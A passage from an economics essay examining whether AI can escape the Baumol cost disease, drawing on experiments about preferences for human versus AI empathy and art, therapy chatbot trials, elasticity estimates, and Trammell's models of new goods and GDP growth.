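Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, with joint work by humans and AI falling in between. They also valued a human-made piece more highly when they saw it alongside AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI. The spread of AI art could therefore create a new premium for human work. Even if each human painting sold for more, total spending on human paintings might not rise, because people might buy fewer of them.

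Imas's main business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. Only the notes involve extra human attention, which weakens the example. The company also hasn't rejected automation in general, and told Fortune (2026) that it would expand its use of AI wherever this helped staff serve customers and "deepen customer connection".

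According to Imas, education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That is far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's 5% to 10% would suggest, but much of their work is not relational. A hotel guest may want a friendly welcome at the desk without caring who washes the sheets. The dispute is largely about how much of each job customers want a person to do, which total employment doesn't measure.

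### Rating the same words from a person and a machine

Psychologists have tried to measure the value of a human source by changing only the label on a message. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described an emotional experience of their own and received a sympathetic reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings after reading them.

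The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that labeling a reply as human or AI made little difference when the reply mainly showed understanding, but mattered when it expressed shared feeling or concern. Many participants also chose to wait for a human reply over getting an AI reply immediately. Some chose to wait for a person to read their story even though they would get no reply, so for them even a perfectly worded AI reply would not have been a substitute.

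Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with 272 participants and a newer model that wrote better. The human label still raised the average empathy rating by about 0.7 points out of ten, or 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original.

An experiment on relationship advice had a different result. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice for someone facing a possible break-up. Humans had written half of it and GPT-4 the other half, and the labels didn't depend on who had really written each piece. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, these were the average ratings for quality on a five-point scale:

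| Who wrote the advice | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Labeling AI-written advice as AI lowered its rating by about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Apart from the label, people rated the AI's advice about half a point higher than human advice, so they still preferred it when both were labeled correctly. This supports Restrepo's argument that capability can make up for the absence of a human. However, the researchers had chosen the AI texts that earlier readers found most human, and participants were judging advice to someone else. People may care more about whether a human is listening when the problem is their own.

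Earlier studies mostly found resistance to AI. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had helped produce it. In another 2024 experiment, AI replies made people feel more "heard" than human replies did, as long as they thought a human had written them. In both cases, people may have responded less well to AI because they distrusted it as well as because they wanted human contact. Patients may reasonably doubt medical advice from a system with no record of success, but that doubt should fade if the system proves reliable.

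Participants in these experiments didn't have to pay the real difference in cost between a human and a machine. Someone who rates a human reply 0.7 points higher might still choose the machine if the human charged $150 an hour.

### Therapy with and without a therapist

Therapy is a harder test for AI because patients need to get better as well as enjoy the conversation. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that the university's researchers trained on established forms of psychotherapy. They gave 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders unlimited access for four weeks and assessed them again four weeks later. Average symptoms fell by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. Participants used the chatbot for an average of six hours, equal to about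 eight therapy sessions, and rated how well they could trust and work with it about as highly as patients usually rate human therapists.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, compared Therabot users with 104 people on a waiting list. The results therefore don't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, and the percentages include any recovery that would have happened without it. Researchers also monitored the conversations in case someone was in danger. Heinz said no AI system was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

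Results for other chatbots are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) combines ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants and finds an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations over the comparison groups. In eight studies of anxiety, with 1,161 participants, the chatbots made no significant difference.

A Swedish trial compared AI with human therapists more directly. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, recruited 263 adults for a nine-week online course. Four groups received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. Either AI or a human therapist wrote the feedback, and the researchers told participants, truthfully or not, which had written it. A fifth group took the course without feedback,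 and a sixth was on a waiting list. A psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent and changed none of them.

Before treatment, 74% of applicants considered human feedback more credible than AI feedback. By the end, patients with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback on a 68-point scale of social anxiety. The plausible range ran from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse, so the trial could not establish that AI was as good. What the researchers told patients about the source of the feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to how well they felt they worked with their therapist. However, the trial had far fewer than the 480 participants planned, and patients often doubted what they were told.

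Feedback from any source had no detectable benefit over taking the course alone. The therapists in the trial may therefore have added little, which makes it a weak test of whether AI can replace what a good therapist adds. But the groups taking the course ended up nearly 14 points better than the waiting group, and another patient can work through the same written course at almost no extra cost. If that result holds up, part of this service could escape the Baumol constraint without AI.

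Of the participants, 49% said they would choose feedback from a human, 13% preferred AI and most of the others had no preference. After treatment, the researchers offered to tell them whether a human or AI had really written their feedback, and only about 20% wanted to know. People who care deeply about having a human therapist would presumably have asked, although some may have felt sure of the answer already.

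### What people choose outside the laboratory

Surveys cited by Festor and colleagues found that 52% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 regularly use AI as a conversation partner, and that a third of people in the UK have used it for emotional support. These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which people preferred to wait for a human. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes a similar paradox in which people sometimes rate AI's replies as more empathic but still prefer to get empathy from a person.

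Some people may use AI because no human is available. The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every mental health provider, according to one of the Therabot researchers. A teenager who talks to a chatbot at two in the morning is probably not turning down a therapist. Use of AI therefore doesn't prove that people would choose it over a human if the price and wait were the same. But people rarely have that choice, and fewer will have it in future if human service becomes more expensive as AI becomes cheaper.

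Driverless taxis are a simpler case, since most passengers just want to reach their destination. Once they trust the car, they have little reason to prefer a human driver. Their willingness to ride in one shows that people can overcome a fear of machines, but not whether they would give up a favourite teacher.

Our longest experience with replacing a human service comes from live music, Baumol's own example. Coey notes the irony that people have developed good substitutes for a live string quartet over the past 150 years. If a quartet plays for an hour to an audience of 500, the four musicians provide 500 hours of listening for four hours of work, or 125 hours each. If they record the performance and people play it a million times, each musician provides 250,000 hours of listening. This leaves out rehearsals and studio staff, but the gain is still enormous and doesn't require the musicians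 to play faster.

People now listen to music mostly on recordings, even though recordings lack the sight of the players and the company of an audience. Recordings let them hear almost any piece at home, at any time, for very little money. Many people still prefer a live performance and sometimes pay a great deal for one. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell observes that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet the share they spend on human performers is roughly zero. At that share, even a sharp rise in concert prices has almost no effect on total growth.

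People who listen to recordings, however, are still hearing human musicians. The experiments with art labels suggest that many people would mind a machine musician more than they minded not having the musician in the room. Recordings also can't respond to each listener, so they could replace much of a quartet's work but not a violin teacher's.

AI can increasingly provide that kind of individual response, so it could do for lessons and advice what recording did for concerts. Whether people accept it would again depend on what they are paying for. An adult who wants to fix a bowing problem may be happy with a machine that detects the mistake and explains it, but a child who practises mainly to avoid disappointing the teacher may still need a human teacher.

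## Whether spending moves toward the goods that become cheap

If AI made films, software and holidays very cheap, a family might buy so much more of them that violin lessons became a minor part of its budget, even if it still insisted on a human teacher. Services with slow productivity growth would then hold back overall growth less, even though machines had not replaced them.

This reply relieves the Baumol constraint only if people spend more on a product when it gets cheaper. If the price halves, they have to buy more than twice as much. The reply is easy to overrate because people nearly always buy more of something when its price falls, even if they don't spend more on it.

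### How prices change spending shares

Suppose people divide their spending between a fast-improving good F and a slow-improving good S, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is constant. Then

s_F/s_S = k(p_F/p_S)^(1−σ)

where s_F and s_S are the spending shares, p_F and p_S are the prices, and k is a constant that reflects tastes. If F becomes ten times cheaper relative to S, the ratio of the shares changes by a factor of (1/10)^(1−σ).

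Suppose the two shares are equal at first. With σ at 0.5, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.32, so the share of the cheap good drops from 50% to about 24%. With σ at 2, the ratio rises to 10 and the share to about 91%. Larger price falls push the shares further apart:

| σ | Purchases of F relative to S after a tenfold price fall | Share of F after a tenfold fall | Share of F after a thousandfold fall |
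|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as high | 17% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 24% | 3% |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 76% | 97% |
| 2 | 100 times | 91% | 99.9% |

Relative purchases of the cheap good rise in every row, but its share of spending rises only in the last two.

Growth depends heavily on these shares. Suppose the workforce is fixed and output per worker rises 40% a year in the fast sector and 1% in the slow one. The economy grows about 10% a year if the fast sector has 24% of spending, and about 36% if it has 91%.

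In *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, Ngai and Pissarides (2007) found that when σ is below 1, labour in the production of consumer goods converges on the slowest sector, while sectors that make machines and materials keep some of their workers. The model combines this shift with steady growth of the whole economy, but it measures total output in units of investment goods, so slow progress in consumer goods doesn't affect the total. Chain-weighted GDP counts both kinds of goods and would show the slowdown, so the model's steady growth doesn't refute Baumol.

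### What people buy as they get richer

The share rule assumes homothetic preferences, so that only prices can change how people divide their budgets. In practice, income changes this too. The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises 1% and prices stay the same. Economists call a good a necessity if its elasticity is below 1 and a luxury if it is above 1, in which case its share of the budget grows with income. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes, richer households may not want more cars or fridges, but they are likely to want more health care, which has an income elasticity above 1.

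A simple way to combine the two effects is to add them:

yearly growth of s_F/s_S ≈ (σ − 1)π + (η_F − η_S)y

Here π is the rate at which the fast good gets cheaper relative to the slow one, y is the growth rate of real income, and η_F and η_S are the two income elasticities. Suppose π is 5% a year, y is 3%, and η_S is 0.5 higher than η_F. The income effect then lowers the ratio of spending on the fast good to spending on the slow one by 1.5% a year. If σ is 0.5, the price effect lowers it by another 2.5%, for a total fall of 4%. If σ is 2, the price effect raises it by 5%, so the fast good gains share. If σ is 1.2, the price effect raises it by only 1%, so the fast good loses share even though the two goods are substitutes.

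The income effect can also shift spending toward the fast good. If the fast good is the luxury, with an income elasticity 0.5 higher than the slow good's, its share of spending rises in this example even when σ is 0.8.

Rapid automation would strengthen both effects, because falling prices also make people richer. Suppose the slow good never improves, σ is 1.3, and the slow good again has an income elasticity 0.5 higher. Real income then grows at π times the fast good's share of spending. The two effects cancel when that share is 60%, because the price effect (0.3π) then equals the income effect (0.5 × 0.6π). At that share, if productivity in the fast sector grew 50% a year, the economy would grow about 30%. A taste for human services could therefore reduce growth substantially without stopping it, provided σ is above 1.

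### Cheap services that replace expensive ones

Services make up about four fifths of American output, so future growth depends heavily on how people choose among them. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) divided services into "progressive" industries, whose productivity grows faster than the average for services, and "stagnant" ones, where it grows more slowly. They fitted a model to American data since the Second World War and compared the model's assumptions about tastes with a survey of household spending.

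Goods and services as a whole were complements, as in earlier research, but stagnant and progressive services were substitutes. Spending therefore shifts toward progressive services as their prices fall. But stagnant services were also luxuries, so rising incomes shift spending toward them.

To measure the past effect, Duernecker and colleagues recalculated productivity growth as if each of 63 industries had kept its early post-war share of the economy. Total factor productivity would have grown 0.81% a year between 1949 and 2019, instead of 0.57%, and ended 18% higher. The loss was largest in the 1980s, at 0.48 percentage points a year, and had fallen to 0.13 points by the 2010s. The loss in output per unit of labour was smaller, averaging 0.16 points a year over the whole period.

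Duernecker and colleagues also expect the future loss to be smaller. Most of the past loss came from the shift out of goods, which now make up only a fifth of the economy, so little of that shift remains. In their model, stagnant services can take nearly all spending only if their productivity grows fast enough. If they did so without improving at all, incomes would stop growing and people would no longer shift toward luxuries. Progressive services would keep getting cheaper, and spending would move back to them. If productivity in stagnant services grows more slowly than a certain rate, their share of spending falls to zero, however strong the income effect is.

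An earlier version of this research, *Structural Change Within the Service Sector and the Future of Baumol's Disease*, estimated that the slowdown over the next half century would be about half as large as in the last. American productivity growth fell from 2.31% a year in 1947–67 to 1.06% in 1996–2016, and the paper attributed about a third of that fall to the changing mix of industries.

This evidence is encouraging for the reply to Baumol because much of what AI produces, such as advice, tutoring and entertainment, competes with other services. But an average across two broad groups can hide large differences between particular services. People may readily watch a film at home when restaurants get expensive, but find no substitute for a nursing home. The projections also assume modest differences in productivity growth, similar to those of the past. They are reassuring about ordinary growth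 of 1% or 2% a year, but much less informative about an economy in which some prices fall by half every year.

### Software gains share while computers lose it

Businesses seem to respond to falling prices more strongly than households do, at least when they invest. Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2026), in *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, estimated σ between goods and services in three kinds of American spending from 1947 to 2020. It was 0.28 for household consumption and between 1.8 and 4.1 for investment. It was between 0 and 0.52, depending on the sector, for intermediate inputs, which are the materials and services that companies use up in production.

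Businesses invest in services, mainly software and research, and in goods, mainly machinery, vehicles and buildings. Suppose services start with a fifth of investment spending and their price relative to goods halves. Their share rises to about 30% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between services and goods, is 1.8, and to about 68% if it is 4.1.

Earlier studies had found that goods and services were complements in investment too. Gaggl and colleagues attribute their different result to how those studies measured prices. Official figures give one price index for professional and technical services, which combines software and research with lawyers and vets. Investment accounts for only about 5% of what service industries sell, so the index can rise with the price of legal advice even while software gets cheaper. Gaggl and colleagues instead assembled prices for 30 kinds of investment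 and 68 kinds of consumption. They found that services for consumption had become more expensive relative to goods, while services for investment had become cheaper.

In Gaggl and colleagues' model, the shift toward fast-improving investment goods produced about 20% of American growth since 2000. If productivity in each sector keeps growing at a constant rate, the same shift more than offsets the Baumol constraint in the rest of the economy, and total growth speeds up slightly. This is the clearest case of spending moving toward goods that become cheaper. But the estimate of σ may be too high, because it was obtained by matching long trends in prices and investment shares. If companies bought more software partly because programmers had invented new uses for it, this method would attribute that increase to lower prices.

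Evidence from computers suggests that spending does not move toward goods that become cheap. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s before falling to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti cite this share as evidence of weak links.

The computer share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, which suggests that σ is below 1 but not very low. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, that fall implies a σ of about 0.84. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks, the share rule would have cut the share to 0.9%. If the true value is as low as 0.3, something else must have held the share up, and the obvious candidate is that computers kept taking over new tasks.

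Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) also find limited substitution in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a study of 12 countries. They compared changes in prices and cost shares across nine industries in Europe and the United States. The elasticity of substitution was between about 0.4 and 0.9 for every pair of inputs they examined, including labour and digital equipment. In their projection, where prices of software, computers and communications equipment fall 10% a year, these inputs' share of costs reaches zero within 30 years and labour's share rises.

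In their equation, the share reaches zero partly because it loses a similar number of percentage points each year. With a constant σ below 1, it would keep shrinking but never reach zero. The data also end in 2019 and leave out the software industry, where substitution may be easier.

In more recent American data, by contrast, Bontadini and colleagues report that the share of income going to software, including research on software and AI, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the increase was in the industries that produce software. The rise elsewhere was modest, although it looks larger if you include payments for cloud computing, which official statistics treat as running costs. So far, this is better evidence of a boom among AI producers than of the whole economy shifting its spending toward AI.

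Gaggl and colleagues measure how companies divide their investment budgets between software and things like machinery, while Bontadini and colleagues measure how companies divide all their costs, including wages. Their findings can both be true, because software's share of investment can rise while the share of total costs going to digital equipment as a whole falls. Faster investment would still raise growth for a time, but households appear to want goods and services in fairly rigid proportions, so the gains reach them more slowly.

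### When demand outran falling prices

In some industries, demand has grown faster than prices fell, but only for a time. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied American cotton textiles, steel and cars over as much as two centuries. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry hired more workers. Later, productivity kept rising but demand hardly responded. The number of production workers in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

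Bessen measured this change with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when a product's own price falls 1%. For a product that takes up little of the budget, this is close to σ, and the dividing line is again 1. Above 1, a price cut raises total spending on the product; below 1, it lowers it. Bessen calls the estimates very rough, but the pattern is the same in all three industries:

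| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

How much a price cut increases purchases depends on which uses of a product people can already afford. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is expensive, while curtains are worth it only when cloth is fairly cheap. At high prices, most uses are too expensive, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have clothes, curtains and spare sheets, a further cut leads to very few.

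To see how spending rises and then falls, suppose a household has 100 possible uses for cloth, and the number worth the money shrinks exponentially as the price rises. Bessen considers this pattern, among others.

| Price per use | Uses worth buying cloth for | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 27 |
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 9 |

The first halving of the price almost quadruples spending. By the last row of the table, the household has met 90% of its possible needs and spends little more than it did at the start.

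Income effects change in the same way. Cotton cloth behaved like a luxury in the nineteenth century and a necessity in the twentieth. Bessen argues that prices mattered more than incomes in these industries. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose about thirtyfold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell roughly a thousandfold. Demand also rose sharply after inventions such as the power loom in 1814 and Ford's assembly line in 1913, which is hard to explain by gradually rising incomes.

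AI services may still be in the early part of this pattern. Many people who could use a lawyer, a private tutor or a financial adviser can't afford one, so cheaper versions could attract much new spending. Bessen's earlier paper, *Automation and Jobs* (2017), offers some support for this. Between 1984 and 2007, greater computer use was associated with significant job losses in manufacturing but a weak increase in employment in other industries, where needs were presumably further from being met. Employment is only an indirect sign of spending, and the comparison doesn't prove that computers caused the difference.

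Demand for AI services may not stay strong, even if it starts that way. Bessen limits the forecast to 10 or 20 years because falling prices could eventually saturate markets for health care, finance and other services too. Very fast progress would bring saturation sooner. A thousandfold fall in the price of cotton cloth over two centuries averages about 3.4% a year. At 30% a year, the same fall would take 19 years. Demand for AI services could therefore rise and fall within one generation, unless cheap AI kept opening new markets.

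### Why past elasticities may mislead

Every estimate so far comes from products that existed when economists collected the data, but σ can change when someone invents a closer substitute. Recorded music became such a substitute for concerts, and video calls became one for some business trips. High prices in slow sectors encourage such inventions, just as they encourage automation.

A change in σ can quickly make a forecast wrong. Suppose a cheap good and a slow service start with equal shares of spending, and σ is 0.5. If the good's relative price falls tenfold, its share drops to 24%. An economist who measured σ during that period would expect a second tenfold fall to reduce the share to 9%. But if a new version of the good is a much closer substitute for the service and raises σ to 2, the second fall raises the share to 76%.

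Past data could also make substitution look easier than it will be. Among services with slow productivity growth, people presumably give up the easiest to replace first, so σ falls as the harder ones remain. New technology can also increase demand for the human work around it. Bessen notes, for example, that employment of paralegals rose as software for searching legal documents spread rapidly.

Bontadini and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, warning that elasticities could rise above 1 and labour's share of income could fall if AI takes over tasks that previously needed human judgement or changes how companies combine tasks. They suggest tracking the price of AI services alongside AI's share of income. If the price keeps falling while that share rises well beyond the software industry, spending is moving toward what AI makes cheap. That would be hard to see in today's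 official statistics, which have no price index for AI services and don't count most cloud purchases as investment.

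## New goods: how they displace slow sectors and how they create new ones

A new product can shrink a slow sector without automating any of its work. Polio vaccines emptied the wards where nurses had looked after patients in iron lungs, and this didn't require nurses to become more productive. If AI helped to find a drug that prevented dementia, families would spend much less on nursing homes, even if no robot could ever do a care worker's job.

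New goods could therefore relieve the Baumol constraint even where people reject every existing alternative to a slow service. The effect on growth follows from averaging goods by their spending shares. If a new good takes over a share s of all spending and nothing else changes, real GDP growth rises by

s × (growth of the new good − growth of what it replaces)

Suppose slow services take 60% of spending and grow 1% a year, while everything else grows 10%. The economy then grows 4.6%. The table shows its growth after a new good takes a fifth of all spending, either from the slow services or from the fast goods:

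| Growth of the new good | Total growth if it replaces slow services | Total growth if it replaces fast goods |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 2.8% |

Even a new good that grows much faster than the slow services, say 5% a year, lowers total growth if people pay for it by cutting back on goods that grow 10%.

For new goods to remove the Baumol limit, people have to buy them in place of slow services, and machines have to keep getting better at making them. Psychotherapy was once a new product, but every hour of treatment took an hour of a therapist's time, so it added to the slow sector. A new good also has to keep its share of spending as it gets cheaper, or another new good has to take its place.

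### How often new products replace old ones

Shoppers switch to new products quickly. Broda and Weinstein (2010), in *Product Creation and Destruction*, studied a large part of the American consumer economy and found about four times as much entry and exit among products as among jobs and firms. They also found that, in a typical year, households spent 40% of their money on goods less than four years old and 20% on goods that would disappear within the next four.

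Most of this turnover happened inside existing companies, and much of it was probably minor, such as a new flavour of yogurt replacing an old one. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) studied American businesses in 1976–86 and 2003–13 and concluded that most growth came from improving existing kinds of product rather than creating new ones. They inferred this indirectly, partly from how few people worked for young firms, but it suggests that the 40% figure greatly overstates how often people start buying a new kind of product.

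Larger replacements do happen over decades. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of film cameras, which manufacturers improved until few improvements remained. Digital cameras then made new improvements possible in sensors and software. Gas lamps gave way to incandescent bulbs and then LEDs, and the phonograph gave way to magnetic tape and then digital recording. In the paper's model, companies run out of ideas for each product, but new products keep the whole economy growing. When the model is fitted to American data, output per person grows 2% a year, and would grow 1.78% even if the population stopped growing. This result depends on the assumption that each new product starts at a quality proportional to the average of existing ones, without which improvements in quality would eventually stall.

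In most of these examples, one manufactured product replaced another, so they help explain how a fast industry stays fast but are less informative about slow services. The economist Diane Coyle gives a closer precedent in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). A fifteenth-century scribe took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript, and all of Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. The scribes' trade vanished without getting any faster, because printing gave readers a different product that served most of the same purposes.

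Printing now accounts for 0.5% of British GDP, and electricity generation for about 2%. Both displaced slow, laborious work, then became so cheap that people spent little on them. Growth then depended on what people bought next.

### A slow good in a fully automated economy

Full automation might seem to guarantee that the next goods will be fast ones, because machines could make all of them. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that it doesn't. The example has two goods, and each person's satisfaction is

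U = log x₁ + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of each good. Every extra unit of good 1 adds less than the one before, while every unit of good 2 adds the same amount. Events then unfold in three steps:

1. At first only good 1 exists, and output grows 2% a year. Full automation arrives when each person consumes exactly one unit.
2. The technology that automates production also makes good 2 possible, at the same cost as good 1. For 14 years, productivity in both grows 30% a year. A second unit of good 1 would add less satisfaction than a unit of good 2, so people go on buying one unit of good 1 and spend all their gains on good 2. GDP grows 30% a year. With continuous compounding, output multiplies by about 67, and each person ends up with one unit of good 1 and 66 of good 2.
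3. From then on, productivity in good 1 grows 100% a year, and productivity in good 2 stops growing. Whenever good 1 becomes twice as cheap, people buy twice as much of it, so its share of spending stays at 1/67.

GDP growth is now 100% divided by 67, or 1.5% a year. This is slower than before automation, even though machines make everything and output of one good is growing very fast. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown 100% a year.

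The exact figure depends on the set-up. With annual compounding, people would have 38 units of good 2, and GDP would grow about 2.5%. But if good 1 could give only limited satisfaction, its share would shrink toward zero, and so would GDP growth.

The example doesn't explain why productivity in good 2 should stop growing. In the later essay on GDP and prosperity, Trammell gives two reasons why newer goods might improve more slowly. Research has to cover more products, so if a fixed group of researchers could raise productivity 5% a year in one good, they could raise it only 0.5% a year in each of ten. Producers also learn by doing, so they learn slowly while a good is still expensive and they make little of it. Both reasons are plausible, but neither applies everywhere. Semiconductors, for example, are a fairly recent invention, but their output has grown much faster than that of live music.

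This effect differs from the familiar problem of measuring the value of new products. If a new app is free, or costs much less than people would have paid for it, official statistics leave out part of its value. Economists can in principle correct for this by measuring what the product is worth to people. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) did so for Facebook and smartphone cameras by offering people real choices about giving them up. The omissions can be large. Accounting for products entering and leaving the market lowered the measured rise in the cost of living by 0.8 percentage points a year for the products Broda and Weinstein studied.

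Trammell set up the two-good example so that this problem doesn't arise. When good 2 appears, it is just expensive enough that nobody buys any, so there is no uncounted benefit. Measured growth would still be 1.5% even if the statistics were perfect.

### Why the order of inventions affects GDP

In Trammell's second example, an economy produces only food until someone invents the string quartet. Food output grows 5% a year throughout, and quartet performances grow 1% a year once they are common. People can enjoy only so much of either one in a day. As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less and less, so quartets take a growing share of spending and GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%.

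The speed of this fall depends on how quickly people tire of a good. In the example, the value of one more unit eventually falls in proportion to c^(−θ), where c is the quantity and θ is above 1. Spending on the good is then proportional to c^(1−θ). If θ is 2, the ratio of food spending to quartet spending halves about every 18 years. If the two start with equal shares of spending, GDP grows 3% a year at first, 2.3% after 18 years and 1.8% after 36.

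People in this economy have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they also have music. They are clearly better off, but their GDP is lower than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. If a government then banned quartets, GDP would fall further. The economy would end up with the same goods as one that never had quartets, but a lower official GDP.

This can happen because the tastes in the example are not homothetic. With homothetic tastes, multiplying both options by the same number never changes which one a person prefers. But a hungry person would choose a full meal and no music over a crumb of food and a few notes of music. If both options were a million times larger, the first would have more food than anyone could eat and still no music, while the second would have plenty of both, so most people would switch to the second. The choice changes because people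 can have enough food and can do without music.

If everyone had the same homothetic tastes, real GDP would depend only on the quantities of goods, so the order in which they grew wouldn't matter. Otherwise it can matter a great deal. Suppose goods A and B each double once, and each starts with half of all spending. If A doubles first, people become satiated with it, and B's share rises to 80% before B doubles. If B doubles first, the shares stay equal. The final quantities are the same either way, but assuming that shares don't change while a good is doubling, real GDP rises by a factor of 2^0.5 × 2^0.8, or about 2.5, if A doubles first, and by 2^0.5 × 2^0.5, or 2, if B does.

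Returning to fixed-year prices would make the order irrelevant, but the totals would be absurd. In a comment on Trammell's two-good example, Jess Riedel put the 1949 price of a transistor at about $1,000 and current production at almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At that price, a year's production would be worth billions of times the world's actual output.

### Riedel's objection

Riedel's main point was that the two-good result requires neither automation nor new goods. In Riedel's version, good 2 is available from the beginning, and its productivity grows more slowly than good 1's. People buy only good 1 until they have so much of it that they would rather have some of good 2. Spending then shifts, and GDP growth falls from good 1's rate toward good 2's. This would still happen if automation suddenly made both goods cheaper by the same factor at any point. The slowdown comes from the shape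 of the utility function, the formula that describes what people want, and Riedel considers it an ordinary Baumol effect.

On this view, past growth is a reasonable guide to growth after automation, and studying what people and future AIs want would improve forecasts more than guessing at new products. Riedel expects rapid growth as long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

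Trammell agreed that the mathematics is the same but thought the example still counters a common reply to Baumol. Supporters of the explosive forecast often look for an important service that only humans can provide, don't find one, and conclude that the Baumol constraint will disappear. In the two-good example, the constraint appears even though machines can provide everything.

Their remaining disagreement is about timing. If automation only sped up the existing economy, it would be a coincidence for an unusually slow good to become important just then. Trammell argues that it needn't be a coincidence, because the advances that automate production would also change which goods people can make. An economy growing 30% a year becomes a thousand times larger in about 26 years, and people that rich might want very different things. A slow good would only have to appear at some point during that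 growth.

Riedel asked which products people could never make without full automation, even with unlimited time, and could think only of contrived examples, such as handmade paintings of the automated economy. The lack of better examples is a good objection to the idea that automation creates goods that would otherwise be impossible. It is a weaker objection to Trammell's point about timing, because a product that would otherwise have taken another 500 years to invent is, for practical purposes, new if it arrives in 2040.

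Trammell would still be surprised if slow new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, and notes that new goods could also be faster than average and add to growth. So the two-good example shows that full automation doesn't guarantee fast GDP growth, but gives little reason to expect slow growth.

Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, suggested that the result depends on whether the new goods mainly need human labour or machines. In Tadepalli's account, machines gradually took over the production of existing goods in the past, but new goods that needed a lot of human labour kept appearing, and these kept wages rising. If the goods that AI makes possible mainly need machines, Tadepalli expects that productivity in making them will keep growing and the slowdown won't happen. Trammell replied that GDP growth can stay modest even if output of every new good grows explosively.

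### When every good becomes free in turn

Riedel had suspected that the result needed extreme differences between goods in how quickly people tire of them or how their productivity grows. In Trammell's third model, people like all goods equally, and output of every good eventually becomes infinite.

The goods form an endless line, and good n becomes free at time n. Until then, each unit's price equals the time left. Consuming x units of a good gives satisfaction of 1 − e^(−x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Everyone has a fixed budget of 1/4. People buy only goods that are less than one year from becoming free, because later goods are too expensive. They buy −log i units of a good that will become free in i years.

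| Time until the good is free | Units bought | Spending on it, relative to the peak | Growth in its quantity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.11 | 26% | 1,055% |
| 0.5 years | 0.69 | 94% | 289% |
| 0.37 years | 1.0 | 100% | 272% |
| 0.1 years | 2.3 | 63% | 434% |
| 0.01 years | 4.6 | 13% | 2,171% |

A good's output grows fastest when it is very new or almost free, but people spend little on it then. Its growth rate is 1/(−i log i) and its spending share is proportional to −i log i, so the two cancel. Every good that people are buying contributes equally to GDP growth, and the total stays at 400% a year forever.

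Trammell gives the example of the *Canterbury Tales*. Anyone can now open as many digital copies as they like for free, so output of that good has already exploded. This doesn't show up as explosive growth because readers spend their money on new books. Bessen's research found a similar pattern in cotton cloth. Trammell tentatively suggests that this pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since families stopped responding to higher output by having more children.

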